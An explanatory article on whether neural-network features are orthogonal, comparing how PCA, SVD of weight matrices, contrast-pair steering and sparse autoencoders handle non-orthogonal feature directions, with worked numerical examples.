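# Orthogonality assumptions in neural network interpretability and whether learned features respect them

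## What it means for features to be orthogonal

Neural network interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained network represents, where, and in what form. Much of the work begins by splitting a network's internal activity into parts. Two vectors are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, so assuming orthogonality means assuming that the parts are all at right angles to one another. Some widely used methods build in this assumption, while others allow parts at any angle and more parts than the space has dimensions. The choice of method partly determines the result, because a method that can return only orthogonal parts will do so whatever the network contains.

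### Activations, features and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it holds a list of d numbers for each token position, called the activation vector, which is a point in a d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, interpretability work often focuses on the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its coordinate axes are not special, because the model would behave exactly the same if the whole space were rotated and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match. Researchers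 therefore have no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, and they look for meaningful directions instead.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The definition isn't fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a transformer's MLP layer, the part of each block that transforms every position separately. They used the third definition but weren't strongly committed to it. They objected to "any function" because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features.

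The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions and that activations are sums of them. In symbols,

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, zᵢ is the value of feature i on this input, and wᵢ is its feature direction, the vector that the network adds to the activations when the feature is present. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the same sum with a constant offset and with every direction scaled to length one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make it the founding postulate of a theory, adding that only a few values are nonzero on any one input and that the features far outnumber the dimensions. The values may depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes. Only the step from values to activation vector has to be linear.

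How far real networks represent features as directions is an open question. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, that some features have directions, from a strong version, that all do. They report that the strong version is false for some models. Angles between features make sense only if at least the weak version holds.

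### Reading a feature back: two directions 60 degrees apart

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product after each vector is scaled to length one. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction, and −1 for opposite directions. The Gram matrix of a set of feature directions is the table of all their pairwise dot products. According to *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), features can be read out independently when this matrix is diagonal, while nonzero entries off the diagonal produce interference. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these Euclidean angles depend on the coordinates used to describe the network.

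Take two features with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866). Both have length one, they lie 60 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Suppose that on some input feature 1 has the value 2 and feature 2 has the value 1. Then

x = 2·w₁ + 1·w₂ = (2.5, 0.866).

The obvious way to recover feature 1 is to take the dot product of x with w₁. This gives 2.5, but the true value is 2. The extra 0.5 is interference, the error (or sometimes help) that one active feature adds to the reading of another when their directions are not orthogonal. Here it equals the value of feature 2 times the cosine. The error is larger for feature 2 because feature 1 is stronger and adds more interference. The dot product with w₂ is 2, double the true value. Both readings would be exact if the directions were orthogonal.

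Both feature values can still be recovered exactly from x. The dot products of x with r₁ = (1, −0.577) and r₂ = (0, 1.155) are 2 and 1, up to rounding. This works because r₁ is perpendicular to w₂ and has dot product 1 with w₁, while r₂ is perpendicular to w₁ and has dot product 1 with w₂. We call r₁ and r₂ reading vectors. A feature's reading vector is the vector whose dot product with the activations recovers the feature's value, and it equals the feature direction only when features are orthogonal. In the example, each reading vector is 30 degrees from its feature direction, and the two reading vectors are 120 degrees apart.

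The correction amplifies noise in the activations by about 15 percent, because each reading vector has length 1.155 rather than one. For two unit directions in a plane, the required length is one over the sine of the angle between them, so features only 10 degrees apart would need reading vectors of length nearly six.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw the same picture with a "cat" and a "happy" feature and derive the general condition for accurate linear reading. Each feature direction must be nearly orthogonal to the reading vectors of the other features, but not necessarily to their feature directions. In an extreme example, they start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large common vector to every feature direction, and add a different large common vector, almost perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector. All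 the feature directions then point almost the same way, and each is almost perpendicular to its own reading vector, yet the readings are still accurate on inputs with few active features. The construction depends on long vectors. If both kinds of vector have length one and the permitted error shrinks to zero, the feature directions must become orthogonal and each reading vector must line up with its feature direction.

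Neuroscience has the same distinction under other names. Following work by Haufe and colleagues, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* treats the weights of a trained linear classifier as a "backward" model, which runs from data to label. It converts them to a "forward" model of how the data arise by multiplying them by the data's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. In the running example, if the two feature values are uncorrelated with variance one, multiplying r₁ by the covariance matrix of x gives (1, 0), which is w₁.

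### More features than dimensions

With a third feature in the plane, reading feature 1 exactly would require r₁ to be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two directions that do not share a line, so a linear readout cannot recover all three features exactly if their values can vary freely. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition, and it can work when few features are active at once. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a set of features as being in superposition if each feature overlaps another and some decoder can recover all their values to within a set tolerance. The 60-degree pair meets this definition but not the first, because it has only two features in two dimensions.

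Superposition is also easy to confuse with a mismatch between features and neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features each have their own neuron, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, and rotating them back restores the one-to-one match. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore not proof that their directions overlap.

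### Directions, values and subspaces

"These features are orthogonal" can mean three things. The first is that the feature directions are at right angles, which is the sense used so far. The second is that the feature values are uncorrelated across inputs, so a high value of one does not tend to accompany either a high or a low value of the other. The third is that whole groups of features occupy orthogonal subspaces, where a subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Features within the same group need not be orthogonal to each other in this third sense.

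Two features can have orthogonal directions but correlated values, or uncorrelated values but directions that are not orthogonal. For example, suppose we have eight texts, and each text has a value of 0 or 1 for feature 1, "in French", and for feature 2, "mentions Paris".

| | Both features | Neither | Only French | Only Paris | Correlation of values | Cosine of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
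| Directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 texts | 3 texts | 1 text | 1 text | 0.5 | 0 |
| Directions w₁ and w₂, 60 degrees apart | 2 texts | 2 texts | 2 texts | 2 texts | 0 | 0.5 |

The correlation depends on the input texts, and a different collection can change it without changing the angle. The two effects are harder to tell apart from the activations alone. The two coordinates of the activation vector have a correlation of 0.5 in the upper row and about 0.45 in the lower one, so correlated activations might come from features that occur together or from directions that overlap.

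Huang and Hahn (2025) give a clean, small example of orthogonal subspaces in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active on any input. After training, dot products between features of different groups were zero, while features within a group overlapped. Each group took up five dimensions. Someone who tested random pairs of features would find that about half were orthogonal, but would miss that these were the pairs from different groups.

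Orthogonal subspaces do not require uncorrelated values either. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes, whose outputs were merged into a single token so that the separate processes were not visible in the data. The networks represented each process in its own orthogonal subspace, both when the processes were independent and when each depended on the outputs of those before it, which made their states covary. The data were synthetic and the models tiny, but the results are enough to show that orthogonality between subspaces is not evidence of statistical independence.

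### How many directions fit, and what counts as nearly orthogonal

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues give a standard proof using random vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. The chance that two such vectors have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). This bound falls exponentially with d, so a very large set of vectors can exist in which no pair exceeds μ. For d = 4,096, a common size for a residual stream, the bound guarantees about 28,000 directions with all pairwise cosines below 0.1 in absolute value, or nearly seven per dimension. With a limit of 0.2, which still keeps every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular, it guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷.

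The same construction gives a baseline for judging measured angles. The cosine of the angle between two of these random vectors is a sum of d random signs divided by d. The sum has typical size √d, so the cosine has typical size 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the angle within one degree of perpendicular. Two directions picked independently at random will be nearly orthogonal in any large model, so we learn very little from finding only that two features are nearly orthogonal.

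The cosine between two features should be compared with 1/√d, the typical size for random directions in d dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is typical in 100 dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it is more than six times the typical size, and a random pair would reach it less than three times in a billion. The baseline is higher for coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary (a set of directions used to build up activations). A set of 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has about five billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them will be around 0.1 by chance. A coherence of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in a dictionary of that size, though the same cosine between two features chosen in advance would be striking.

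Small cosines also add up. If 100 other features are active at value one, each in a random direction, their combined interference with a single dot-product reading is typically √100/64, or about 0.16, ten times the typical contribution of any one of them. Whether near-orthogonality is good enough therefore depends on how many features are active together as well as on the angles between them.

### Which methods assume right angles

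Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) always return orthogonal directions. Several methods for probing activations for a known property, or for erasing a concept from them, also rely on orthogonality, sometimes implicitly. Distributed alignment search and the method of Huang and Hahn both learn a rotation of the space, so they assume orthogonal subspaces but assume nothing about the arrangement within each subspace. Treating single neurons as the units of analysis also assumes orthogonality, because coordinate axes are perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other forms of dictionary learning do not make this assumption. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries of an overcomplete dictionary, which contains more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. Each unit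 of a trained SAE is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. PCA and related methods cannot identify more directions than the activations have dimensions, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a key reason the field no longer regards these methods as state of the art.

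## How PCA and SVD impose right angles

PCA takes a set of activation vectors and returns perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each one. SVD is the matrix factorization used to compute these axes. Researchers also apply SVD directly to a network's weights, which requires no data. Both methods return perpendicular directions even when the network's features are 60 degrees apart, so we can't infer anything about the network from the right angles.

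### PCA step by step

The activation vectors from N inputs form the rows of a matrix X with d columns. PCA first subtracts the average row from every row, which centres the data on the origin, and then computes the d-by-d covariance matrix C = XᵀX/N. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C scales without turning, so that Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v.

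Cheng and Hu (2026), in *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA*, define the same axes by a sequence of searches. The first component is the unit vector with the largest variance. Each later component is the unit vector with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components' variances add up to the total variance of the data, and no other set of k perpendicular directions captures more of it than the first k components.

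SVD reaches these axes without forming C. It writes the centred matrix as

X = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns of V are the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are on the diagonal of Σ, from largest to smallest, and σᵢ²/N is the variance along vᵢ. Each column of U lists the inputs' positions along one component, rescaled so that the column has length one. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that keeping only the first k components gives the rank-k approximation of X with the smallest squared error. That error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. Rank k means that all the rows lie in one k-dimensional subspace.

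This theorem determines which subspace to keep (unless σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are equal), but not which directions to use inside it. A linear autoencoder is a network that compresses each activation vector to k numbers and rebuilds it using only linear maps. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, recount the classical result that such a network finds the same subspace as PCA, but its individual directions can be any set that spans it. Requiring perpendicular unit directions, and training the network to work with only the first few of them, recovers the PCA axes in order.

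In d dimensions, a covariance matrix contains d(d+1)/2 separate numbers, too few to determine d directions and their strengths, which have d² unknowns. Requiring the directions to be orthogonal adds d(d−1)/2 conditions, exactly enough to make up the difference. In two dimensions, there are three numbers, four unknowns and one condition. These conditions can always be met because every covariance matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

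### The 60-degree pair under PCA

Take the two features from the first section, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866), and let their values be independent with variance one. The covariance matrix is then

C = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ.

Multiplying C by w₁ + w₂ gives 1.5·(w₁ + w₂), and multiplying it by w₁ − w₂ gives 0.5·(w₁ − w₂). These are therefore the two principal components, and they account for 75 and 25 percent of the variance. Neither is a feature, since the first lies midway between the two features, 30 degrees from each, and the second roughly measures which feature is stronger.

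An input's position along the first component is 0.866·(z₁ + z₂), and along the second it is 0.5·(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the feature values. An input with only feature 1 active therefore has a nonzero position along both components. Deleting the first component from the activations would remove three quarters of the variance that each feature contributes, so it would damage both features without fully erasing either.

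PCA still summarizes the data well. The first component captures 75 percent of the variance, while projecting onto w₁ alone would capture only 62.5 percent, so the blend is a better one-number summary than either feature. PCA also recovers the span of the two features. If they lay in a plane inside a 4,096-dimensional space and nothing else varied, PCA would find that plane exactly and give every remaining component zero variance.

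Small changes to the example move the axes a long way:

| Features | Variances of values | Correlation of values | Variance shares | Angle from each feature to its nearest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 60 degrees apart | 1 and 1 | 0 | 75%, 25% | 30°, 30° |
| Two, 60 degrees apart | 4 and 1 | 0 | 86%, 14% | 7°, 37° |
| Two, 90 degrees apart | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 75%, 25% | 45°, 45° |
| Two, 90 degrees apart | 4 and 1 | 0 | 80%, 20% | 0°, 0° |
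| Two, 90 degrees apart | 1 and 1 | 0 | 50%, 50% | arbitrary |
| Three, on lines 60 degrees apart | 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | 50%, 50% | arbitrary |

PCA recovers the features only in the fourth row, because it needs perpendicular directions, uncorrelated values and unequal variances together. The first and third rows have identical variance shares, as do the two collections of eight texts in the first section, so we can't tell from the shares whether the directions overlap or the values are correlated.

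The second row shows why the leading component can nonetheless look meaningful. When one feature has much more variance than the others, the first component lies close to that feature's direction. The later components must be perpendicular to the first, so they may not align with the other features. As the variance of feature 1 grows, the second component approaches (0, 1), which is 30 degrees from w₂ and points along feature 2's reading vector.

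In the last two rows the eigenvalues are equal, so C is a multiple of the identity matrix and every direction is an eigenvector. Software still returns two perpendicular axes, but sampling noise determines their directions. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a milder form of the same problem, since a small change in the data can rotate the axes far within their span.

Superposition makes such ties likely. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy network to store 20 features in ten dimensions. The features formed ten opposite pairs, spread equally in all directions. If the feature values were independent and had equal variance, PCA on those activations would return ten arbitrary axes for the 20 features.

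### Why covariance is not enough, and why sparsity helps

If the two feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, the covariance matrix is C = WWᵀ. For any rotation R, (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. Infinitely many pairs of directions, at many different angles, therefore produce the same covariance matrix, and PCA returns the one perpendicular pair among them.

If the feature values follow a normal distribution, no other method can do better from the activations alone, because the mean and covariance describe the data completely. With other distributions, the shape of the cloud carries information beyond the mean and covariance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, draw three clouds with the same principal components: a normal distribution, a mixture of several normal distributions, and the outline of a dinosaur.

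Sparsity is one kind of extra information. Suppose each feature in the 60-degree pair is active on 10 percent of inputs, independently of the other. Then both are inactive on 81 percent of inputs, exactly one is active on 18 percent, and both are active on 1 percent. Almost every nonzero activation vector therefore lies along one of the two feature directions. Both directions would be visible in a plot of the points, but the principal components are still w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂.

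A method can exploit this sparsity by looking for directions that describe each input with as few nonzero numbers as possible. An input with one active feature needs one number if the directions are w₁ and w₂, but two on the PCA axes. Wang and colleagues give a condition under which such descriptions are unique. The spark of a dictionary of directions is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset, meaning one in which some direction is a combination of the others. If the spark exceeds 2m, no input has two different descriptions that each use at most m directions. Three directions in a plane, no two of them on the same line, have a spark of three, so with one active feature per input the description is unique even though there are more features than dimensions. Independent component analysis instead relies on the values being statistically independent.

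### Components that come from the scale or order of the data

PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on scale. Language models often have a few residual-stream coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Suppose the 60-degree pair of features occupies two coordinates with a total variance of 2, and a third coordinate has variance 98. The first component is then the third coordinate, and keeping only enough components to explain 95 percent of the variance would discard both features. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation removes the imbalance but also changes the angles between features.

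Ordered data can produce a subtler artefact. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed PCA on random walks, which are paths where each step is independent of the previous ones. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, different steps are nearly perpendicular. Before centring, the dot product between two positions on the path therefore depends only on how many steps they share, which is the number taken to reach the earlier one. Every such walk has nearly the same table of dot products, and so nearly the same PCA plot.

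When PCA is applied to a random walk of n steps, the position along component k at time t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 percent for the first and 15 percent for the second. Plotting the first two components against each other gives a parabolic arc, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so a path with no preferred direction looks as if it bends steadily in a plane. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these predictions.

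PCA plots of a network's weights over the course of training are a common way to picture how it learns. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift. Such a walk can also trace an arc in a PCA plot, so an arc is weak evidence that training changed direction.

Smoothness alone can have the same effect. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), the paper Dyer and Kording were commenting on, showed that wave-shaped components arise from data that vary smoothly in time or space, or that contain shifted copies of one signal. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives the general reason, which is that the components approximate the sine and cosine waves of Fourier analysis when the data's statistics do not change from place to place.

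A worked example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how time shifts turn one signal into several components. Suppose many brain cells respond with the same bump of activity z(t), but cell i responds with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is approximately aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t), where z′ is the rate of change of z. Because the shifts vary from cell to cell, the data no longer lie along one direction, and PCA adds a second component shaped like the derivative. With larger shifts, higher derivatives also contribute. Treating each component as a separate signal would therefore overcount the signals.

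Language-model activations ordered by token position, date or numerical size could easily meet the same conditions. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability study of a network trained on nuclear physics data, lists the signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The network's representation of proton number showed a split between even and odd numbers in its first two components, a rapid alternation that smoothness would not place so early. This is a reasonable argument that the split is not a phantom oscillation, though running PCA on equally smooth random data would be a more direct check.

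### PCA on contrast pairs

Researchers can also use PCA to look for one chosen concept. In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a set of methods for reading and controlling concepts through a model's activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes their method, which starts from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an answer that shows a behaviour and one that does not. The researcher records the activation vector for each text, subtracts one from the other within each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. Adding a multiple of that component to the activations, which researchers call steering, should then push the model toward the behaviour.

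PCA finds the directions in which the differences vary most, so it can miss the concept, which is what the differences have in common. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by the same vector, the differences would have no variance and the first component would be undefined. The average of the differences would still equal that vector.

This objection depends on how the software centres the data. Suppose the pairs are meant to isolate feature 1 of the running example, but feature 2 also varies by accident, so that each difference is w₁ + e·w₂, where e has mean zero and variance one. The average difference is w₁. Standard PCA subtracts this average, leaving only e·w₂, so it returns w₂ instead of w₁. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, also offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint. Each pair then contributes plus and minus half its difference, so the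 overall average is already zero and centring doesn't remove w₁. The covariance matrix is a quarter of the one computed earlier, and the first component is w₁ + w₂, 30 degrees off target. If the variance of e were a quarter as large, the error would fall to 7 degrees. Neither version determines the sign of the result, so *EasySteer* flips the vector when the positive examples project lower on it than the negative ones.

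Im and Li compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. They steered at the same layer and tuned the strength of each vector on separate data. The average difference beat contrast-pair PCA in accuracy on all seven behaviours, by margins ranging from 6 points for survival instinct and wealth seeking to 48 points for self-awareness (80 versus 32 percent). In their plots for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples separated along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found.

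They also proved that the average difference minimizes the mean squared distance between the shifted negative examples and their positive partners. That is a basic property of averages and guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour, so the evidence comes mostly from the experiment, which covers one fairly small model. Practice has nevertheless moved toward the difference of means, which is now the most common way to build steering vectors for language models, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it as the simpler and well-supported choice.

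### Singular vectors of weight matrices

SVD of a weight matrix asks for no inputs or labels. For a matrix W that turns an input x into Wx,

Wx = σ₁u₁(v₁·x) + σ₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

Each term takes the dot product of the input with a right singular vector vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and writes the result along a left singular vector uᵢ. The matrix therefore reads along the right singular vectors and writes along the left ones. Some papers multiply from the other side, which swaps these roles, as in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP.

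An MLP layer's input matrix maps the residual stream to the neurons, and its output matrix maps the neurons back to the residual stream. The right singular vectors of the input matrix and the left singular vectors of the output matrix are directions in the residual stream. The other two sets of singular vectors are patterns across neurons. A nonlinear function sits between the two matrices, so the terms of one decomposition do not connect one-to-one with the terms of the other.

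Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions, can each be described by two combined matrices. The query and key matrices combine into QK, which scores how strongly one position should attend to another. Each term of its SVD multiplies the amount of one direction at the attending position by the amount of another direction at the attended position. The value and output matrices combine into OV, which determines what the head copies once it attends. The head reads along OV's right singular vectors at the attended position and writes along its left singular vectors at the attending position. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works in 64, so Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had at most 64 nonzero terms per matrix to examine.

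One way to interpret a direction written to the residual stream is to see which tokens it promotes by multiplying it by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) cites a 2022 report as showing that this method often yields readable clusters of tokens for singular vectors of MLP and attention matrices, and that researchers can edit a model through these vectors. SVD does not determine the sign of each pair uᵢ, vᵢ, so the lowest-scoring tokens deserve as much attention as the highest-scoring ones.

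SVD is appealing mostly because it requires no training run, choice of dictionary size or random seed, and its terms sum to the exact matrix. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into pairs of vectors, a "detector" and an "effector", and reports finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network.

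Merullo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that single singular vectors can carry a real signal. They studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found "inhibition" heads that stop a later "mover" head from copying the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues used a composition score to measure how well one head's output matrix fits the next head's input matrix. The score is the size of the product of the two matrices divided by the product of their sizes. It was mostly noise when computed on whole matrices. But when they used SVD to split an inhibition head's matrix into 64 terms, one term scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

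They then set individual singular values to zero in the model. Removing the term with the highest score generally cut the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, although one of the four inhibition heads showed little effect. Scaling a single term could switch which name the mover head avoided. This causal evidence holds even if the other terms mean nothing. The channel from a different head, which detects repeated tokens, used two terms, so the evidence supports the plane they span better than it supports either axis. The search also failed for one of the three kinds of connection the team tested, in which an earlier head supplies information to a later head's keys.

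*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) tested many singular directions at once. It attached a learnable weight between 0 and 1 to each singular term of the attention and MLP matrices, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many terms as possible. A small subset of terms was enough on three standard tasks, and single heads held several subfunctions on different directions, some of them hard to interpret. This shows that a few singular directions can suffice for a task, but does not by itself show that they are better units than some other set, such as a rotated or non-orthogonal one. The paper also folded the bias terms into each matrix before applying SVD, a reasonable choice that can change the singular vectors.

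### When singular vectors match features

Franco and colleagues asked why the singular vectors of QK matrices should line up with features. They first considered a head that should attend when one particular feature is present at the attending position and another at the attended position. They proved that the SVD of the trained QK matrix has a single nonzero term, whose left singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁. The vector x₁ is the direction of the feature the head looks for at the attending position, and the columns of this X are all the feature directions that can occur there.

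For the 60-degree pair, XXᵀ is the matrix C computed earlier, and the formula gives (1, −0.577). This is r₁, the reading vector of feature 1, and it lies 30 degrees from the feature's direction because the head has to respond to feature 1 while ignoring feature 2. A feature's reading vector and direction coincide when the features spread equally in all directions, and nearly coincide when the overlaps are small. A head that needed both r₁ and r₂ could not have them as singular vectors, because they are 120 degrees apart and singular vectors must be perpendicular.

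In a larger toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, one head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 40 of these features lined up with singular vectors. The features became orthogonal during training, which reduced interference. The set-up favoured alignment because only one head placed requirements on the features and the 20 target strengths all differed, which avoids ties between singular values. Nobody can observe the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia directly, so the team tested whether a few singular terms account for most of an attention score in these models, as they should if features align with singular vectors. The models passed this test, but a head could also pass it if its singular vector was a reading vector 30 degrees from the feature direction.

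### One set of features, many matrices

Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, but SVD treats each matrix separately. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, one writing w₁ and the other writing w₂. These directions are the columns of the output matrix, so each neuron matches one feature perfectly. But the matrix's left singular vectors point along w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, by the same calculation as for PCA. If another layer writes feature 1 twice as strongly as feature 2, the top left singular vector of its output matrix is 7 degrees from w₁ instead of 30. If a layer writes only feature 1, that vector points exactly along w₁. The singular vectors differ because each matrix uses the same features in different proportions.

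A singular value also measures what a matrix would do to inputs spread equally in all directions, but real activations are not spread that way. Manvi and Tajreen studied this mismatch in Gemma-2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, applied SVD to each block, and compared the share of the layer's actual output along each resulting direction with the share along a random direction. In the MLP output matrix of layer 6, the average advantage over random was 0.107 for the blocks and 0.016 for SVD of the whole matrix. The blocks had the larger advantage at nearly every depth.

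Part of this gap arises because directions from different blocks need not be perpendicular, so their shares can count the same output several times. With the default settings, the MLP output matrix yields 18 blocks and 36 directions. If all 36 directions were perpendicular, their shares could add up to at most one and average at most 0.028, so an average of 0.107 is possible only if they overlap. Cheng and Hu warn of the same inflation when the components of a sparse form of PCA are not orthogonal. The comparison shows that blockwise SVD finds heavily used directions, but not that these directions together cover more of the output.

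A more informative result is that two kinds of matrix failed the tests on their own: the MLP's "up" matrix, whose output another matrix scales, and the attention value matrix, whose output the head mixes across positions. Both passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with an estimate of the combined map that the model applies in practice. A single stored matrix may not be a unit of the computation, in which case there is no special reason to treat its singular vectors as features.

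The size of a singular value is not a reliable guide to importance either. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the singular values expected from random matrices. Departures from randomness, a sign of learning, appeared among both the smallest and the largest singular values. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the principal components of the activations. Keeping only the terms with the largest singular values gives the best approximation of the matrix in the Eckart–Young sense, but it can discard directions that the model learned to use.

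## How sparse autoencoders do without right angles, and what they assume instead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum,

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and zᵢ is the value of latent i on this input. The model allows more latents n than dimensions d, but it requires that only a few of the zᵢ be nonzero on any one input. If this works, each dᵢ matches the direction of one of the network's features, whatever the angles between them. But the usual SAE computes the zᵢ by a shortcut that is exact only when the directions are orthogonal or nearly so, and the assumption partly returns that way.

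### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the latent values from the activations:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Row i of the matrix W serves as the reading vector of latent i. The encoder takes its dot product with the centred activations, adds a bias cᵢ, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

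‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

where S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse and λ sets how much sparsity is worth in reconstruction error.

The three common types differ in σ and S. A ReLU SAE sets negative results to zero and penalizes the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest results and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied this type to language models. A JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) sets every result below a learned threshold to zero, leaves larger results unchanged, and penalizes the number of nonzero values (the L0 penalty).

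The L1 penalty is the easiest to train with, but it makes active values too small. For one isolated feature with true value z, the loss is (z − ẑ)² + λẑ, which is smallest at ẑ = z − λ/2. The L1 penalty also makes the length-one rule necessary, because otherwise the SAE could halve every latent value and double the length of every direction, halving the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

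Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, so the largest had 256 directions for every dimension.

### Why sparsity can pin down the answer

An SAE uses sparsity to choose among candidate sets of directions, whereas PCA uses orthogonality. When only feature 1 of the 60-degree pair is active, at value 1, the L1 penalty is 1 with the directions w₁ and w₂, but 1.37 with the principal axes.

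Sparsity matters more when there are more directions (n) than dimensions (d). With d = 4,096 and n = 16,384, an activation vector gives 4,096 equations in 16,384 unknowns, so if one code fits exactly, so does a 12,288-dimensional family of others. Looking for a sparse code rules out most of these, because they have thousands of nonzero entries. It leaves a single code only if that code is sparse enough that no other exact fit is as sparse.

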